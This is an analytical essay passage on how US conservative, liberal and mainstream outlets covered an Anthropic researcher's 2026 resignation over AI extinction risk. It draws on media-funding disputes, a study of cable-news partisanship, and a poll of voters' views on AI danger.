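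The newsletter covers *Fox & Friends*, *The Five*, *Jesse Watters Primetime* and *Hannity*, but not *Special Report*. This selection would make Fox look more dismissive than it was, even if the critic had chosen the quotations fairly. The most defensible approach is to compare programmes of the same type, *Special Report* with the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news, and *Hannity* with opinion programmes such as Melber's. Comparing Hannity with David Muir mixes a difference in politics with the difference between an opinion host and a newsreader.

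### Conservative websites

Townhall, a conservative commentary site, expressed doubts about Coxon before Trump commented on him. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), which Townhall published on 10 September, said Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic (RadarOnline says four) and asked how such a junior employee had obtained an exclusive feature in the Wall Street Journal.

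The article's main evidence is about his supporters. Three prominent campaigners on AI risk reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and has invested in Anthropic. Townhall quoted Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, who thought this was the start of a sophisticated publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI.

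Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* suggests a less dramatic explanation. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements, and effective altruists fund some of their organisations. This seems inconsistent with his "Not at all" to Baier, unless asking for advice doesn't count as working with someone. But an ordinary person might also ask for advice before resigning publicly, and Townhall conceded that its evidence didn't necessarily disprove his claims.

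The climate comparison spread through the same group of sites. On 18 September, Twitchy, which belongs to Townhall's parent company, published Kushner (2026) in *Climate Exchange*. Its headline is that AI doomsayers sound just like climate doomsayers.

The Blaze handled the subject more neutrally. Its *Poll* (2026), published on 17 September, reported an opinion poll on extinction and gave both parties' answers without ridiculing either. The writer noted that public belief in a danger doesn't make it real. He also listed Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as people who wanted to pace AI development, and included Trump's objection that America should lead the race.

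Joe Allen, formerly of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, went further than The Blaze and tried to frame the danger in conservative terms. At a debate in Dallas during the Republican midterm convention, he called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. His opponent, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, also invoked a familiar conservative enemy, reportedly suggesting that Chinese psychological operations were behind complaints about AI.

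### Left-leaning doubts

Some of the harshest mockery of the warnings came from the left. Wonkette (2026), a left-leaning political humour site, called the September alarm a moral panic among technology people about problems they had invented. It argued that talk of all-powerful AI helps raise share prices. It also said the companies were promising to regulate themselves before the midterm elections so that politicians wouldn't, a tactic it described as "controlling the narrative".

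Wonkette and Townhall agree that the warnings serve AI companies but disagree about how. Townhall says the companies want regulation because it would shut out competitors, whereas Wonkette says they are trying to avoid it. Both could be partly right, since a company might welcome a licensing rule that only large firms can meet and still resist an outside audit. Neither article gives direct evidence of what the executives intended.

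Wonkette's account of the warnings isn't very accurate. It says Coxon believes that computers are sentient, but his warnings in the interviews were about intelligence and control. An AI, like a badly designed missile, could be dangerous without being conscious. The article also mocks Trump's "hoax" post, so its dismissal of extinction risk shouldn't be counted as support for the president.

NPR also emphasizes present harm, but less strongly. Neely said his team should cover specific harms happening now, not only whether companies were building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In the week after Coxon's resignation, his team also broadcast a basic explanation of why people feared for humanity, in which they tried to separate hyperbole from real cause for concern.

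Jon Stewart, the liberal host of *The Daily Show*, took Coxon much more seriously. Stewart interviewed him on 5 October and said he was "dumbstruck". Left-leaning responses therefore ranged from alarm to ridicule.

### Time's cover and its reporters' funding

Time's issue dated 12 October carried a cover story called "The AI Tipping Point", by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo. Townhall (2026) says the story imagines a future in which AI improves itself beyond anyone's control and overpowers humanity, and that it was meant to frighten readers into supporting heavy federal regulation.

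More specifically, Townhall says that Booth and Perrigo are affiliated with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, part of an effective-altruist network that Moskovitz supports, and that Time reportedly didn't disclose this to its readers. The writer Jordan Schachtel had made a stronger claim on X, that Tarbell funded both reporters and that Moskovitz controlled Tarbell. Townhall quoted this claim without proving it, and Moskovitz's support for the wider network doesn't by itself show that he controls Tarbell.

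Fox News had published a version of the complaint on 4 August, before the cover appeared. Briceno (2026) reported in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that Time and The Verge, a technology site, weren't disclosing that a non-profit with money from an Anthropic investor funded some of their AI reporters. Time doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either version of the complaint.

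Tarbell is open about its connection to Time. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, and lists Time among its past hosts. But a reader of the cover story would have no reason to look there. If Tarbell did pay for part of the reporting, Time could easily have said so in a sentence and let readers decide whether it mattered.

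It is unclear whether the money changed the article. The Tarbell Center also lists CBS News as a past host of its fellows, and Bonilla thought CBS was the calmest of the three networks on 14 September. That is only one example, but it is evidence against a simple rule that newsrooms with Tarbell fellows run scarier stories. The fellows may also go to newsrooms that already want more AI coverage.

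In a memo to staff on 31 August, eight days before Coxon resigned, Time's editors announced what they called a significant investment in AI coverage.

The memo, which TIME (2026) published, says that Nix had joined from the Washington Post two weeks earlier. It also sets out plans for an AI newsletter five days a week and a leadership forum in Washington. These plans give TIME an ordinary commercial reason to put AI on its cover, regardless of who trains its reporters.

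### How the cable channels expressed partisanship before

The best evidence on the channels' earlier coverage comes from *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyses 408,464 news episodes that Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025.

They divided the transcripts into segments of about 800 words, or five minutes of speech. GPT-4o scored 86,131 of these from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The team trained a smaller neural network to imitate those scores and used it to score the other 3.4 million segments. On a test set of 250 segments, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of three trained research assistants. Four other language models, including xAI's Grok, produced the same main patterns, so a political slant in GPT-4o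 is unlikely to explain them.

Monthly medians for the broadcast networks stayed between 49.5 and 50.0. Fox's ranged from 68.4 to 81.2 and rose after every election, whoever won. MSNBC and CNN moved left while Trump was first in office and back towards the centre after Biden's election, although MSNBC moved left again in 2022. The channels also differed in how they took sides:

| Share of segments | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
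|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce their own side's views | 70% | 39% | 23% |
| Express negative sentiment towards the other side | 62% | 53% | 35% |
| Use inflammatory language | 34% | 18% | 10% |
| Focus on facts | 17% | 33% | 49% |

("Own side" means Republicans for Fox and Democrats for MSNBC and CNN.)

Fox was especially likely to praise and attack in the same segment, and Dutta and colleagues report an odds ratio of 12.63 for Fox and 4.20 for MSNBC. If those ratios apply to the segments in the table, about 89% of Fox segments that criticised Democrats also supported Republican views, compared with 39% of those that didn't. The equivalent figures for MSNBC are roughly 55% and 22%. Hannity followed this pattern on his radio show on 14 September, when he attacked Obama for spreading fear and then reassured listeners that Trump had already put guardrails in place.

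In the study, climate change was the only topic on which Fox criticised Democrats more often than it supported Republican views. By comparing AI to climate change, the hosts linked a fairly new subject to one on which the channel was already used to attacking Democrats. The match is suggestive, but the study has no category for AI, and its data end eighteen months before Coxon resigned.

The split between Fox's news and opinion programmes is also old. *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report* 68.1. Baier's straightforward interview and Hannity's ridicule are roughly what a regular viewer would have expected, so they don't show that Fox's position changed between 9 and 14 September.

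### Following Trump or keeping to old habits?

The National Memo argues that right-wing media followed Trump's lead. If so, hosts should have become more dismissive after his posts, whereas hosts who were keeping to older habits should have held much the same views beforehand.

Several hosts made the same climate comparison as Trump soon after he posted it, and Hannity cited the president's assurances. But the timing is weaker evidence for the National Memo's account than it first seems, because the hosts would probably have discussed AI that Monday even if Trump had stayed silent. Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown on the Saturday, and Monday was the first weekday after that.

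Several conservatives had reached similar conclusions without Trump. The Dossier had set out the climate comparison in detail months before, and Thayer and Townhall were questioning Coxon's motives by 10 September. On *The Five*, Dana Perino said she had been "very skeptical last week", before the posts, though she said this only afterwards. Trump may have taken the comparison from conservative media.

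Townhall published sceptical articles both before and after Trump's posts, and its position changed little. On 10 September it wrote that its evidence didn't necessarily disprove Coxon's claims. Its later article on Time said the reporters' funding didn't necessarily mean the concerns were unfounded. Neither article adopted Trump's word "hoax" as its own conclusion.

I think old habits therefore explain more of the evidence, though Trump's posts may explain why so many Fox hosts used the same comparison so quickly. What Hannity, Ingraham, Watters and Cain said about Coxon from 8 to 11 September would test this. If they were already laughing at him, Trump changed little, but if they were worried, the National Memo is right.

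Dutta and colleagues' results show Fox becoming more conservative regardless of who was president, but they can't settle the matter. Their score measures agreement with conservative views in general. If Trump changed what counted as the conservative view of AI, Fox could follow him exactly and keep the same score. Their data also end three months into his second term.

Salon's *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (2026) extends the National Memo's theory, arguing that Fox moved gradually as Trump grew closer to the technology industry. If so, loyalty to Trump would be one of the old habits, and the two explanations would be hard to separate. Trump also sent mixed signals. By 29 September he was boasting to reporters about a late-night dinner with Amodei, whose warnings he had dismissed two weeks earlier.

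On the other side, CNN and MS NOW took the warnings seriously under a Republican president who rejected them, which fits their earlier tendency to move left when Republicans hold office. But CNN and Fox both interviewed Coxon five days before Trump's posts, and Wonkette ridiculed the fears behind AI regulation even though Obama had urged Democratic candidates to make regulation central to their campaigns. Party leaders' positions don't explain much of the coverage in these cases.

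### What voters thought

While the outlets argued, Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults from the research firm Public First. The Blaze gives the results, with respondents sorted by their presidential vote in 2024:

| | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
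| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The right and the left had equal shares of voters in the most pessimistic group. In the top three rows combined, 61% of the right and 72% of the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the poll included about 650 voters from each side, the margin of error on that 11-point gap would be around 5 points, so the left was probably somewhat more worried. The 14-point gap on a pause isn't clearly larger than the 11-point gap.

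Still, most Republican voters saw a risk that Fox's opinion hosts were comparing to a false alarm. Conservative viewers who thought the danger was real would have agreed more with Baier's interview than with Hannity's monologue. But many of these voters also wanted development to continue, so they could have opposed a slowdown, as the hosts did, while disagreeing with them about the danger.

The interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, from the day before Trump's posts to the day after. The poll therefore gives a reasonable picture of opinion as the dispute became partisan, but it was too early to show whether the "hoax" message persuaded anyone. Repeating the questions later would show whether Republican voters moved towards the hosts' view.
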